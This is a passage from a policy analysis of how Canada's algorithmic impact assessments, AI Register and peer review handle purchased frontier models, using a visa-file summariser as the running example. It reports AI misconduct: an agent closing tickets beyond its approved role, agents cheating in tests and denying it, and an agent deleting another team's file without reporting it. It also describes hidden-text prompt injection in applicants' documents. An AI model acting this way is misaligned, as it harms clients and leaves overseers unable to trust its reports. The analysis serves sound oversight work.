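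Even so, an agent's role can grow after approval. The same guide warns of "automation drift", in which a system's behaviour or use gradually moves away from what the department approved. One of its case studies describes an agent meant only to draft replies and route cases. During a surge in demand, it begins closing tickets because some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. As a result, some clients get incomplete service. Staff can also cause drift if they begin treating an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions. An agent approved to check whether applications are complete could come to influence approvals without any change to its software.

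A department could deal with the summaries by keeping client files out of the general assistant and giving officers a separate tool with its own AIA. IRCC already has half of this arrangement, since it doesn't allow generative AI in support of decisions on client applications. A ban still needs some way to detect violations, such as software that flags case numbers in prompts, because otherwise it mainly helps assign blame afterwards.

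### What the other guidance covers

Defenders of the Directive's scope can reply that it was never supposed to cover everything. Other rules apply to the emails, as well as to summaries and agents. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* collects many of these rules, along with advice on using the tools well.

The reply is convincing for everyday writing. An employee who uses a model to draft an email or a briefing note must check that the text is accurate and unbiased, tell management about the tool, and keep sensitive information out of the tool unless it is secure enough. The guide's examples of low-risk uses are inviting colleagues to a team-building event and editing a draft that other people will review. Requiring officials to answer 106 questions before either task would be clearly excessive, and it would probably teach them to treat the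 AIA as a nuisance.

The reply works less well for client files. The Government of Canada classes a summary of client information as a higher-risk use because it can affect how an officer views and decides a case. Its general guidance therefore refers officials back to the Directive and the AIA, so that guidance can't make up for a missed AIA. The government also doubts whether generative AI is suitable for administrative decisions at all, because the design of the models makes it hard to ensure transparency and fairness.

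The privacy rules are stricter than the advice, but they address a different danger. Employees must not enter personal information into public online tools, because the supplier might keep a copy, which would make this an unlawful disclosure. They may enter it into a system that the government controls or has configured, if the right safeguards are in place. So an officer who has only a public chatbot must not paste in a visa file. Once the department buys a secure assistant, the applicant's data is better protected, but the rule most likely to make the officer stop and think no longer applies. The officer may well take the security approval as permission to paste in the file.

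Departments that deploy a generative tool get more demanding advice. They should test for bias before and after launch, consult the people the tool would affect, plan independent audits, and pause the tool if it misses its performance targets. A department that did all this would have many of the safeguards the Directive requires. But the Government of Canada presents these steps as best practices and tells institutions to tailor them to each use. Following them doesn't produce a published assessment that an applicant's lawyer could read, and they don't require peer review or an explanation of a refusal.

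Some of the guide's advice to individual users is hard to follow. It says employees should try to understand the data behind a model, but acknowledges that this data is difficult to access. It also says they shouldn't use generative AI "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed". Taken literally, that would rule out the visa summary and many emails. An officer with 40 files to finish will probably read it as a reminder to be careful.

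Records are weakest for the uses that officials are most likely to misclassify. Officials must document uses that trigger the Directive, but the Government of Canada considers everyday tasks such as drafting emails more likely to produce only transitory information. If an officer believes that using the assistant to read a visa file is just part of drafting a reply, the prompts that would reveal the mistake may not be kept.

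Suppliers' terms could be another barrier. The Government of Canada notes that OpenAI did not allow customers to use its models for decisions about migration and asylum or public assistance, among other fields, and that Google prohibited automated decisions affecting people's rights or well-being. But companies can rewrite these terms, and a supplier would struggle to tell whether a summary was for an officer.

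The Secretariat's 2024 proposals would have gone further and declared a few uses unacceptable, such as relying on AI to infer emotions to judge someone's risk or abilities. An officer might come close to this by typing one sentence asking the assistant whether an applicant's letter sounded sincere. A ban on a use, like a duty to assess it, depends on someone noticing what the employee typed.

### How many uses departments have assessed

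In April 2024, the government's public collection contained 18 AIAs. By then, Joanna Redden, an associate professor at Western University, had compiled a register of 303 automated tools, 95% of them in federal agencies. She drew on news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. The work took two years, with some help, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*.

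A government spokesperson said that the Directive concerns AI that directly affects individuals or businesses, and that many applications do not. This is partly right. Redden's register includes tools that spot marine mammals in aerial images and track invasive plants, which don't need an AIA. The register also includes projects that had ended or never got past a trial.

But that explanation doesn't cover every case. The Canada Revenue Agency told reporters that it used software to predict how a court would rule in a tax case, and the agency is exempt regardless of how the software affects taxpayers. The federal bankruptcy office used a system to flag possible non-compliance by debtors for analysts to examine. This looks much like the scope guide's example of estimating the probability of fraud, so the office should have an AIA for the system if it introduced or significantly modified it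 after April 2020.

Comparing 18 with 303 therefore doesn't give a compliance rate, because only the tools that meet the five conditions should count. Redden found that the available information often didn't show when a system was introduced, whether it was still running or what data it used. Those facts largely determine whether the Directive applies, so outsiders can't tell whether a department broke the rules or had nothing to assess.

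The number of AIAs has grown slowly since. The World Privacy Forum counted 22 in August 2024, and the Open Government Portal has at least three later ones, for Voice 2 Text, the border agency's Remote Reporting programme (November 2024) and facial recognition for passports (August 2025). If departments withdrew none, the total had reached at least 25 by August 2025. There appears to be no official breakdown by impact level. IRCC's visitor visa and work permit tools are both at Level II, but two assessments from one department aren't enough to infer the levels of the rest.

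There is also no clear case of a published AIA for a system built on a general-purpose model. The most likely candidate is an AI assistant for the federal pay backlog, whose AIA the government's purchasing department released in April 2024. Voice 2 Text is another possibility, since it relies on "AI engines". The portal's short descriptions don't identify the model used in either system. In its 2024 review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed asking departments to name a system's developer and describe its model, which would make such cases much easier to find.

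### The AI Register

The government published its own list, the AI Register, on 28 November 2025. It covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early research to tools in daily use, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The OECD describes it as a "minimum viable product" that officials assembled from existing sources, including AIAs and answers to parliamentary questions. A use that none of these sources mentioned could easily be missing.

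*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries using the same framework as the earlier study of visa triage. It found that government employees were the intended users of 86% of the systems, and that language models and other generative AI were among the most common capabilities. Outside suppliers had developed about 156 of the systems (38%), including 46 from Microsoft. Purchased general-purpose tools for staff are therefore a substantial part of what the government runs, and their uses are the hardest to define.

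A tool for staff can still affect the public. One entry in the Register describes a system that highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. This closely resembles the scope guide's example of summarising client information, so being classed as an internal tool does not exempt the system from assessment. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, also in the Register, draws on 28 banks of personal information and ranks possible matches to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the Register about how officers interpret its flags.

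Das and colleagues also found few completed AIAs among the entries, and concluded that there was a gap between the government's formal requirements and the systems it discloses. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Departments were still developing 44% of the systems, so many AIAs may not have been due. Only 21% of the entries reported using personal information, but 24% didn't specify what data they used, so those systems may use it too. Das and colleagues also cite a finding that 4% of Redden's 303 tools, or about 12, had a public assessment. That is fewer than the 18 AIAs in the government's collection, possibly because some of the 18 covered tools that Redden's register lacked.

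Missing entries are a more serious problem than entries with little detail. Chinook doesn't appear under that name, although IRCC lists it elsewhere. The study covered only what departments had disclosed, so it can't show how many other tools are missing.

The Secretariat deliberately left AI inside "low-risk commercial products, such as virtual assistants or spell checkers" out of the Register, which is the most important omission for purchased assistants. The exclusion makes sense for spell checkers, but a virtual assistant is low-risk only while staff use it for low-risk work. If the department classes the product by its everyday use, the licence can stay out of the Register and the officer's summaries can go without an AIA. Some assistants do appear in the Register, such as CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting regulator that several other departments have adopted or adapted.

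The government had committed to a fuller register, with information on how models were trained and how departments check quality and reduce bias. It consulted the public on the next version between January and March 2026 and planned to report the results that autumn, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. For a general-purpose assistant, the most useful addition might be a field recording whether staff may enter client files.

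## Whether one impact level can describe a general-purpose model

Once a department recognises that its officers are using a model to summarise visa files, it has to assign an impact level to either the model or the task of summarising. The second premise is that officials can assign a level that reflects the risk. Whether they can depends heavily on which of the two they rate, and also on how they answer questions about things only the supplier knows.

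### Why a level belongs to a use

Officials can't complete the Canadian questionnaire for a model until someone chooses a task for it, because they have to describe the administrative decision that the system supports, estimate how long its effects could last and judge whether anyone could reverse them. Different uses of the same model could therefore produce different answers and fall at any of the four impact levels. If a department insists on one level for the model, the only cautious choice is the level of its highest-impact use, because an average would understate the danger to the people affected by that use.

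Published assessments show how little the score depends on the technology. IRCC gave its work permit tool a raw score of 52, although the tool contains no AI and relies entirely on rules written by staff. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives a raw score of 54 to the AI assistant for the federal pay backlog. The assistant compares account data with policies and writes a summary with advice for the employee handling the case. Both tools are at Level II.

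This isn't necessarily a flaw, since the way staff use a tool can matter more than how it works. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool* describes a real counterpart of the visa summary, a tool that extracts details from a veteran's disability application and medical records and summarises them for the person deciding the claim. If the summary supports a favourable decision, staff can approve the claim without reading every document. If it doesn't, they must review the whole file before deciding. An omission in the summary therefore shouldn't be enough to cause a refusal, although an unfavourable summary may bias how staff read the file. The department also says it compared decisions made with and without the tool.

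If an immigration department used the same model without the rule about reading the whole file, its summaries would be more dangerous to applicants. An impact level for the model alone would not reflect this difference, which lies in the instructions to staff. The Claim Summary Tool has had its own published AIA since February 2026, according to its open-government record.

Instructions can also be the main cause of errors. The watchdog of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined a project that automated parts of the process for claims about high blood pressure. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* reports that the summary sheets lacked comprehensive blood pressure readings and that 16 of the 60 claims reviewed contained inaccurate or inconsistent determinations. It attributes the inaccuracies largely to confusing guidance, a cause that testing the software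 alone would have missed.

### Scoring the visa summary twice

Officials will often lack information about a purchased model. The Government of Canada tells them to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. Published AIAs show the points beside each chosen answer, so we can estimate how this rule affects the visa summary's score.

We can estimate a raw score for a frontier model that summarises visa files through hosted access by starting with the 52 points for IRCC's work permit tool and changing only the answers that would differ. Visa files contain scanned documents, so the model would get 4 points for analysing images, as the pay assistant did. IRCC gave its lowest ratings for the effects on people because its tool can't refuse anyone, but a summary can contribute to a refusal. Rating the effects on rights, equality, health and economic interests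 as "moderate" instead would add another 4 points, if each uses the scale shown for health in the pay assistant's AIA, bringing the raw score to 60.

The remaining changes concern the supplier. Officials with full knowledge would answer that the algorithm is a trade secret, that its results are difficult to explain and that a private company collected the training data. Neither published form shows the points for these answers, because both departments gave the opposite ones. The questionnaire's public code, in Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, attaches a weight to every answer, and its sample yes-or-no question gives 3 points for "yes" and none for "no". This estimate therefore assumes 3 points each for secrecy and difficulty of explanation. It also assumes 4 points for a private collector of training data, since there are four options and "your institution" scores 1. Because the 4 points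 would replace that 1, the three changes would add 9 points, for a raw score of 69.

If officials treat all three answers as unknown, they choose the lowest options and the score stays at 60. They also record that the immigration department collected the training data for a frontier model.

The rule has the opposite effect on mitigation questions, where the lowest-scoring option gives the department no credit. If the supplier doesn't say when it changes the model, officials can't claim the 2 points each for logging changes to the model, identifying the version behind each decision and keeping change control records. Losing these 6 points matters only if the department needed them for the 15% discount. In the version of the questionnaire used for both published forms, the pay assistant earned the discount with 38 mitigation points, while the work permit tool missed it with 35.

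| Safeguards | Knowledge of the supplier's model | Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As for the work permit tool | Full | 69 | 35 | 69 |
| As for the work permit tool | Missing | 60 | 29 | 60 |
| As for the pay assistant | Full | 69 | 38 | 59 |
| As for the pay assistant | Missing | 60 | 32 | 60 |

So not knowing the answers lowers a department's score by 9 points if it never qualified for the discount. If it had only just qualified, it also loses the discount, and its score ends up about where it started. A department with more safeguards than the discount requires would benefit from both the unknown answers and the discount.

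The older version had fewer questions, so these totals only indicate the size of the effect. Measured against the current maximum of 169, scores of 59 to 69 are all at Level II, and ignorance doesn't change the level. It could change the level of a project near a boundary. The housing-benefit software with a raw score of 90 would be at Level III without the discount. If 9 of its points depend on information the supplier withholds, it falls to 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II and lets the software decide alone. (The current maximum for mitigation is 77 points, not 75, so the discount now starts at 62 points rather than 60.)

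A careful official could avoid much of this. Anyone buying a frontier model knows that the department didn't collect its training data, and a supplier's refusal to explain its methods is good evidence of a trade secret. But in the pay assistant's AIA, officials answered that the algorithm wasn't secret or difficult to explain and that their own institution had collected the training data. They didn't name the model. If the assistant runs on a purchased language model, as its written summaries suggest, these answers describe only what the department added to it.

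Other questions are harder to answer without the supplier. In the 2025 wording from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, officials say whether the training data represents the clients and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination. They can answer "unsure" to both, with an explanation. This is better than guessing, but it is hard to reconcile with the instruction to pick the lowest-scoring option. If "unsure" carries more points than "no" on the bias question, an official who follows the instruction would have to report that there are no such biases and describe how the department confirmed this. That description might at least show readers that the answer was a guess.

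The rule makes some sense at the design stage, when a department may not have chosen its data or software and can correct its answers before launch. With a purchased model, the department may never get the information. The Treasury Board could instead require the highest-scoring option for an unknown risk and keep the lowest for an unknown safeguard. Departments would then have a reason to press suppliers for answers, and suppliers whose answers were reassuring would be easier to buy from. Some harmless uses would get too high an impact level until the supplier replied.

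### Hazards the questions leave out

Even complete answers would miss some of the risks of a frontier model, such as the same fault appearing in many departments at once. Officials state what proportion of their own clients the system will affect, but no question covers how many other government systems run on the same model. A model that misreads foreign bank statements could harm someone's visa application, then their work permit application and later their benefit claim. An official who used the same model to review an appeal might miss the error too.

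Another hazard is indirect prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document redirects the model that reads it. An applicant, or a dishonest consultant, could put white text on a white page telling the model to describe the finances as excellent. The assessment's closest question is whether the system could be at heightened risk of exploitation by malicious actors, with fraud as the example. A "yes" doesn't distinguish a model that ignores hidden instructions from one that follows them. Using a closed system earns mitigation points but doesn't prevent this attack, because the hidden instruction arrives inside the applicant's file.

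Agents add the risk that software will exceed its instructions. Officials answer questions about whether automation is full or partial, whether staff need permission to use the system and whether it connects to other IT systems. In both published forms, a "yes" to the question about connections scored 4 points, so an agent that can only look up a file would get the same 4 points as one that can also close the case. No question covers whether the model stays within limits on what it may do. The Government of Canada's separate guidance on agents doesn't change the score.

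This risk has already appeared in tests. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation in 2026. Asking an agent afterwards what it did is a poor check. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat when questioned, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted the action, they often described it as allowed.

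### How much the choice of model matters

Two frontier models can behave very differently. But a department choosing between them for the same task would give nearly identical answers about each in an impact assessment, because both would be secret, hard to explain and trained by a private company.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.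 In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

In Gray Swan's results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the two Google models shows that knowing the supplier isn't enough to predict the rate. If an immigration department used one of these models as an agent to recommend visa approvals, the choice of model could matter more than many of the answers on the form. For example, an agent told to reduce a backlog might mark difficult files as complete. Officials have to describe the model and explain why they chose it, so a diligent team could report Gray Swan's results there, but a written description doesn't change which duties apply.

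These rates shouldn't be read as forecasts for government work, because the tasks were for agents and an assistant that only summarises has fewer opportunities to cheat. Rankings may also depend on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests of earlier models, with 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, a much narrower gap. The claim in the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) is plausible, but a department would need tests on its own kind of work to know how large the problems were.

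There is still good reason to treat the differences as properties of the models. Gray Swan gave them the same tasks, so differences in use can't explain the gap. The AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, says that cheating depends substantially on training techniques and not only on ability. Neither buying the most capable model nor carefully describing the use therefore settles the question.

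### A classroom test of the forms

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) also provides some direct evidence of how people cope with assessing a general-purpose system. The researchers ran an exercise with 38 students in a university course on AI and ethics. They randomly divided the students into teams of three or four, with each student playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team worked on one of three forms: Canada's AIA, one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or one from Microsoft.

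The product was an imaginary AI that could hold realistic video conversations. Half the teams assessed it as a general-purpose product whose users would choose what kind of character to talk to. The others assessed it as a tool for first-round job interviews. The model had the same abilities in both cases. Students answered questions about the product before and after the exercise, which took place in one 80-minute class in March 2023.

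The use that students assessed strongly affected what worried them. Students assessing the interview tool more often chose fairness as the most urgent issue, while those assessing the general-purpose product more often chose safety or human autonomy. Half of all students changed their choice after working through a form. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94.

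Students using each of the three forms reported that parts of it didn't fit the general-purpose product. This complaint was especially common with the Canadian form, probably because it requires an end use. One student thought the questionnaire was "designed for someone both creating a model and applying it". This is a problem for a purchased model, because the supplier creates it and the department applies it. Another student, using Microsoft's form, wanted to select several answers because the human role could differ between applications.

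The forms also influenced which harms people noticed. Five students added stereotyping to their main concerns afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's form. Several who used the American form added effects on children. The forms had prompted them to consider these subjects. If that happens in government too, leaving prompt injection off the form will make officials less likely to think of it.

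Some students couldn't see how the Canadian form turned answers into points. One wanted to review a finished draft to see which choices would lower the score. This could help a team find safeguards to add, but it could equally help the team pick answers just to get a lower score.

The study is small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no tests of statistical significance. The students had only a one-paragraph description of the product and none of the experience that an immigration officer or government lawyer would bring. Some of their confusion may have come from the exercise rather than the form, which Canada has since revised. But a department considering a general-purpose model may not know much more than these students did about how the model would be used. Johnson and Heidari conclude that such systems may need an assessment designed for them.

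### Three ways to score a purchased model

A government can score each use separately, score the model once based on its worst plausible use, or check the model once and add a short assessment for each use.

| Approach | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Score each use | Many forms, with repeated questions about the same model | Faults shared across uses, and uses nobody reports |
| Score the worst plausible use | Heavy duties for harmless work | Differences between models, and uses nobody imagined |
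| Check the model, then each use | A skilled central team and access to the model | Faults that appear only when a particular model meets a particular task |

Canadian departments currently score each use or system. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), for example, describes an AIA for a second pay assistant, which searches approved policies and writes summaries for staff handling pay cases. Two forms for two assistants are manageable, but a thousand uses would require 106,000 answers, many about the same model. Fifty offices could also give fifty different accounts of its training data, and the least informed office might get the lowest score.

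Scoring a model by its highest-impact use would require only one form per model, but it would apply rules meant for visa decisions to an employee's email. Some of those rules, such as a duty to explain refusals, would make no sense for an email to a colleague. Nearly all frontier models could help decide asylum or benefit claims, so they would receive about the same high level, which wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A department could forbid the dangerous uses and score the rest. This is reasonable if it can enforce the ban, but otherwise the lower level could understate the model's impact.

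The combined approach already exists in outline. Virginia's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* begins with an assessment of the proposed use before procurement. During procurement, officials complete a separate supplement on the vendor system's transparency, bias testing, security and training data, and use it to set contract requirements. A third document covers deployment and operation. EU legislation also sets separate duties for models and for their uses.

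Canada would do better to check each model once for the whole government than to repeat the check for every purchase. A central team could test how often a model follows hidden instructions or exceeds its permissions, and record which departments rely on it. Each department would then answer the questions about its own decision, clients and staff. The government shouldn't average the two results, because a model's good test results don't make an asylum decision less serious. Instead, the use could set the impact level, and the model check could limit what the model may do. A model that often fails these tests might be acceptable for editing letters but not for an agent that can change case records.

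This approach would cost the most to set up, and officials might treat a model that passed as safe for every use. A general test could also miss a slight bias against one country's documents that appears only in visa work. The short assessment would still need a trial on real or realistic files, such as a comparison of decisions made with and without the summaries.

### Levels as a way to assign duties

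Defenders of Canada's system can object that this expects too much precision. The Government of Canada describes the requirements as proportionate to the impact level, and doesn't present the score as a measure of the probability of harm. Four broad levels are enough to decide which projects need a deputy head's approval and which need only basic safeguards. Each level spans about 42 points, so if scores were spread evenly, an error of 9 points would drop only about one in five of the projects above Level I to a lower level.

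The scores should be read cautiously because both the points and the answers are rough. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. In the pay assistant's AIA, officials rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate", explaining that the tool would make employees' work less dull, so a benefit to staff raised the risk score. They rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the assistant advises on their pay. The World Privacy Forum warns that misinterpreting scores like these can create further risks, especially when guidance and documentation are poor.

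This defence is a convincing argument against demanding exact scores. It is weaker for projects near a boundary, and it assumes that the duties address the risk. An officer already makes the final decision on a visa, so under the April 2023 rules, moving the summary from Level II to Level III would mainly add training, published documentation and a senior official's approval. None of these involves testing whether an applicant's letter can redirect the model. A duty to run that test would have to apply to any general-purpose model that reads applicants' documents, whatever its score.

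## Who could peer review a frontier model, and with what access

Under Canada's rules, a peer reviewer would most naturally be the one to check whether an applicant's letter can redirect a model, which takes particular skills. The third premise is that qualified people can carry out such a review. They can probably review the summarising tool and how officers read its output. The model itself is harder to review, because few people have the expertise and the supplier usually decides what they may see.

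### Who qualifies and what they examine

Under the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a department with a Level II or III system must consult at least one qualified expert. The expert can come from any level of government, a university, a non-governmental organisation, a specialist contractor or an advisory board that the Secretariat designates. Level IV requires two experts and limits federal reviewers to four bodies, including the National Research Council and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The visa summary would probably be Level II, so one reviewer would be enough.

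The Government of Canada published its guide to peer review on 6 January 2025, nearly six years after the Directive took effect. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, though a department may accept a mix of education and experience. The experience can be technical, such as building or testing AI systems, or in ethics, privacy or public policy. Nobody has five years' experience of reviewing products like ChatGPT, which turned four in November 2026, so a department would have to accept experience with older systems.

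The Government of Canada strongly recommends using several reviewers, because one person rarely knows both the technology and its effects on people. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports a similar lesson from officials, that technical experts with no background in rights or law may be ill-equipped to complete the AIA itself. For the visa summary, a sensible team might be someone who tests language models, someone whose job is to attack them, and a former visa officer.

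Reviewers start by checking the AIA answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with the problems. They then examine data, fairness, privacy, security, model development and the plans for running the system. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. In their report, reviewers separate major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers the report and the department's response before launch.

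Under two provisions, a reviewer could approve a purchased model, such as a visa summariser, without ever running it. Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", so a supplier's refusal doesn't prevent a review. They can also assess the department's documents without reproducing the results.

The guide is strict about conflicts of interest between reviewers and the department. Payment can count as a conflict, and so can two departments reviewing each other's systems. The guide covers reviewers' ties to the supplier less thoroughly. Those ties may matter more for frontier models, because many of the people who know the models best have worked for, or received research funding from, the companies that make them.

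### Nobody set a standard to meet

Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Directive, told a parliamentary committee studying a proposed AI law that early on, people looked for "the acceptable standards or the bar that they'd need to meet", and that nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca). She was talking about the Directive's requirements in general, but the lack of a standard is a particular problem for a peer reviewer, who has to decide whether a system is good enough.

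The guide only partly solves this problem. A December 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* has 49 main questions. Reviewers decide whether the evidence of bias testing is "sufficient" and whether the system performs at "an acceptable level", but the checklist gives no figure for either. Two competent reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a summariser that omits an important document from 2% of files.

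A single error limit for the whole government would be a mistake, because a 2% error rate has different consequences in visa processing than in a count of marine mammals. But a department could set its own limit for each project and publish it before the reviewer starts. Otherwise the department will be tempted to accept whatever error rate the system had.

Several questions are also written for a department that built its own model. Reviewers judge whether the training data represents the clients, whether its source is documented, and whether the developers chose suitable features (the characteristics a model uses to make predictions). A department that buys a frontier model can't answer the first two, and the third hardly applies to a model that reads whole documents. The checklist includes stress testing, but its example is handling large volumes of requests, and it has no question about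 hidden instructions in an applicant's letter.

Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar, whose 2020 report shaped the guide, anticipated part of this. In the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, Millar explains that an outside vendor would have to take part in the review of its product, and that the time it spends providing documents can be expensive. A department that doesn't budget for this help when it buys the model may have to pay extra for it. Bronson adds that departments were assigning responsibility for the Directive's requirements ad hoc. The two researchers recommended a team of AI ethics experts to serve the whole government.

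### What the published reviews look like

There is little public record of these peer reviews. Until the 2023 amendments, departments didn't have to publish reviews, and the rules didn't specify when a review should happen. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledged at the time that some AIAs had appeared only after the system was running. It also noted that non-disclosure agreements can bind reviewers who examine proprietary code, which is why departments may publish a summary instead of the full review.

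One of the more informative summaries covers the work permit model for International Experience Canada, a programme for young people who want to work abroad. A data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed the model for IRCC. The summary is four pages including the cover, and the reviewers describe their work and recommendations on one page. They relied on documents that IRCC supplied, found the model highly accurate and had no significant concerns.

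Relying on documents was reasonable in this case because the model applies fixed rules without AI. A reviewer who has read the rules knows what it will do with any application. But nobody can predict from a frontier model's documentation how it will summarize a visa file. Reviewers who relied on documents to review one would learn what the department intended but very little about what the model does.

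The reviewers made two recommendations. IRCC acted on the first by revising its monitoring plan. The second was that IRCC explain how it would stop officers from being less strict about admissibility when they knew the model had approved eligibility. IRCC replied by describing the revised plan, its training sessions and its user manual, which leaves out the triage rules so that officers won't rely on them too heavily. That precaution wouldn't work for a summariser, because the officer has to read its output.

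According to the Open Government Portal, the AIA record came out on 7 November 2023, the day the model launched, so outsiders had little chance to respond. Posting the peer review went beyond what the rules had previously required, and IRCC has presented it as an improvement in transparency. Applicants could learn from the review that experts were satisfied, but not which rules had sorted their applications. Das and colleagues found a similar gap in the visa case.

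The reviewers' independence is also limited. Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, reviewed IRCC's tool for visitor records, and the National Research Council did the 2018 visa review, so federal bodies carried out all three reviews. A federal reviewer may hesitate to tell another department to abandon a project that ministers support, though that doesn't make the reviews wrong. The public learns even less about reviews of other systems. *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog*, the public record of a machine-learning project, mentions only that the model "has undergone a peer review process" before describing the legal consultation.

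### The model, the system and the officers

A peer reviewer of the visa summary has three things to examine: the model, the system built around it, and how officers use the result. The system includes the instructions, the software that reads scanned documents and the limits on what the model may do. Each kind of access reveals something different about these three things.

| Access | The model | The system around it | The officers |
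|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | How it treats test files that differ in one detail, such as nationality | Whether long files, poor scans or hidden text distort the summary | Little, unless officers take part in the test |
| Logs | Which version produced each summary, and how much repeated summaries vary | Which documents reached the model, and what actions it took | Whether officers opened the full file, and how often they corrected the summary |
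| Supplier's documents | Known faults and the supplier's own test results | Limits on file length, data storage and update policy | General advice on supervision |
| The model's internals | Possible signs that it is using nationality or has recognised a test | Whether a fault comes from the model or from the added software | Nothing |

Querying the model is a useful way to test it for bias. A reviewer can take one applicant's file, change the passport from French to Nigerian, adjust any details that would give the change away, and compare the summaries. Repeating this across hundreds of files could reveal a slant that no officer would notice in daily work. Any department with hosted access can do this without special permission if the supplier's terms allow testing. Asking the model whether it is biased is much less useful, since Britain's AI Security Institute found that models' answers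 didn't reliably disclose even their own cheating.

A reviewer with access to internals can examine the model's parameters and the calculations it makes as it reads a file. In principle, this could show that a model was responding to nationality even when its summary never mentioned it. The methods are still unreliable, and few people can use them. A reviewer can try them on an open-weight model without permission, but needs the supplier's agreement for a hosted one. For a summariser whose output an officer checks, this access would be helpful but probably not essential. It matters more for an agent with permission to change case records, because the reviewer wants to know how the model might behave in situations the tests didn't include.

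The surrounding system is the easiest part to review if the department built it, because the department holds the instructions, the code and the logs. A security tester could plant hidden text in fifty sample letters and find out within days whether any of it changed the summaries. If the department buys staff licences instead, the supplier controls most of the surrounding system as well as the model, and a reviewer may not even be able to see the supplier's standing instructions to the model.

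The supplier's cooperation matters least when reviewing the officers. A reviewer could use the checklist on human intervention from the EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in EU institutions. It covers whether users are qualified in the relevant field, whether they can trace each decision to its grounds, and whether they receive a plain-language account of the system's logic or reasoning. IRCC deliberately kept its rules from officers, so the two bodies disagree about whether knowing a system's logic makes people more careful or more deferential.

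The EDPS checklist also includes confidence scores, which estimate how certain a prediction is. A reviewer should be wary of these scores for written summaries. A language model can easily add "95% confident" to a summary, but that generated figure isn't evidence of accuracy until someone has checked how often summaries with that label are right.

### System cards, outside evaluators and security institutes

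A department might reasonably ask why it should review a model that others have already tested. There are three main substitutes for its own review, and it can rely on each for some purposes.

A system card is free and usually detailed. In it, the supplier reports its tests of what the model can do and how it handles dangerous requests, along with any faults it found. Because the supplier chooses the tests and writes up the results, a buyer should give more weight to the admissions than to the reassurances. If a supplier reports that hidden instructions succeed in 5% of attempts, the department has a good reason to keep the model away from applicants' letters until it has run its own test. A low figure would be weaker evidence of safety, because the supplier probably didn't test the model on visa files. The safety documents that suppliers prepare under the EU's Code of Practice have a similar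 limitation, since they concentrate on very large harms.

Outside evaluators include METR, which measures how long a task models can complete, Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and Gray Swan, which has compared how often agents cheat. Their results are most useful for choosing between models, because an evaluator can give several suppliers' models the same tasks. They are little help in judging whether any of those models can summarise a Punjabi property deed. Evaluators often depend on suppliers for early access, and some earn money from them. Canada's guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest for a peer reviewer, and a department should apply the same caution to an evaluation it didn't commission.

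Government institutes are further from the suppliers' commercial interests, but may lack the legal power to demand access. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes research and some test results, including the cheating tests of earlier models. It also releases Inspect, free evaluation software that a department could use to run its own tests. When the British government founded the institute in 2023, it said the evaluations would not certify any system as safe. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. In its tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. A visa department needs results like this, but the models tested are now old.

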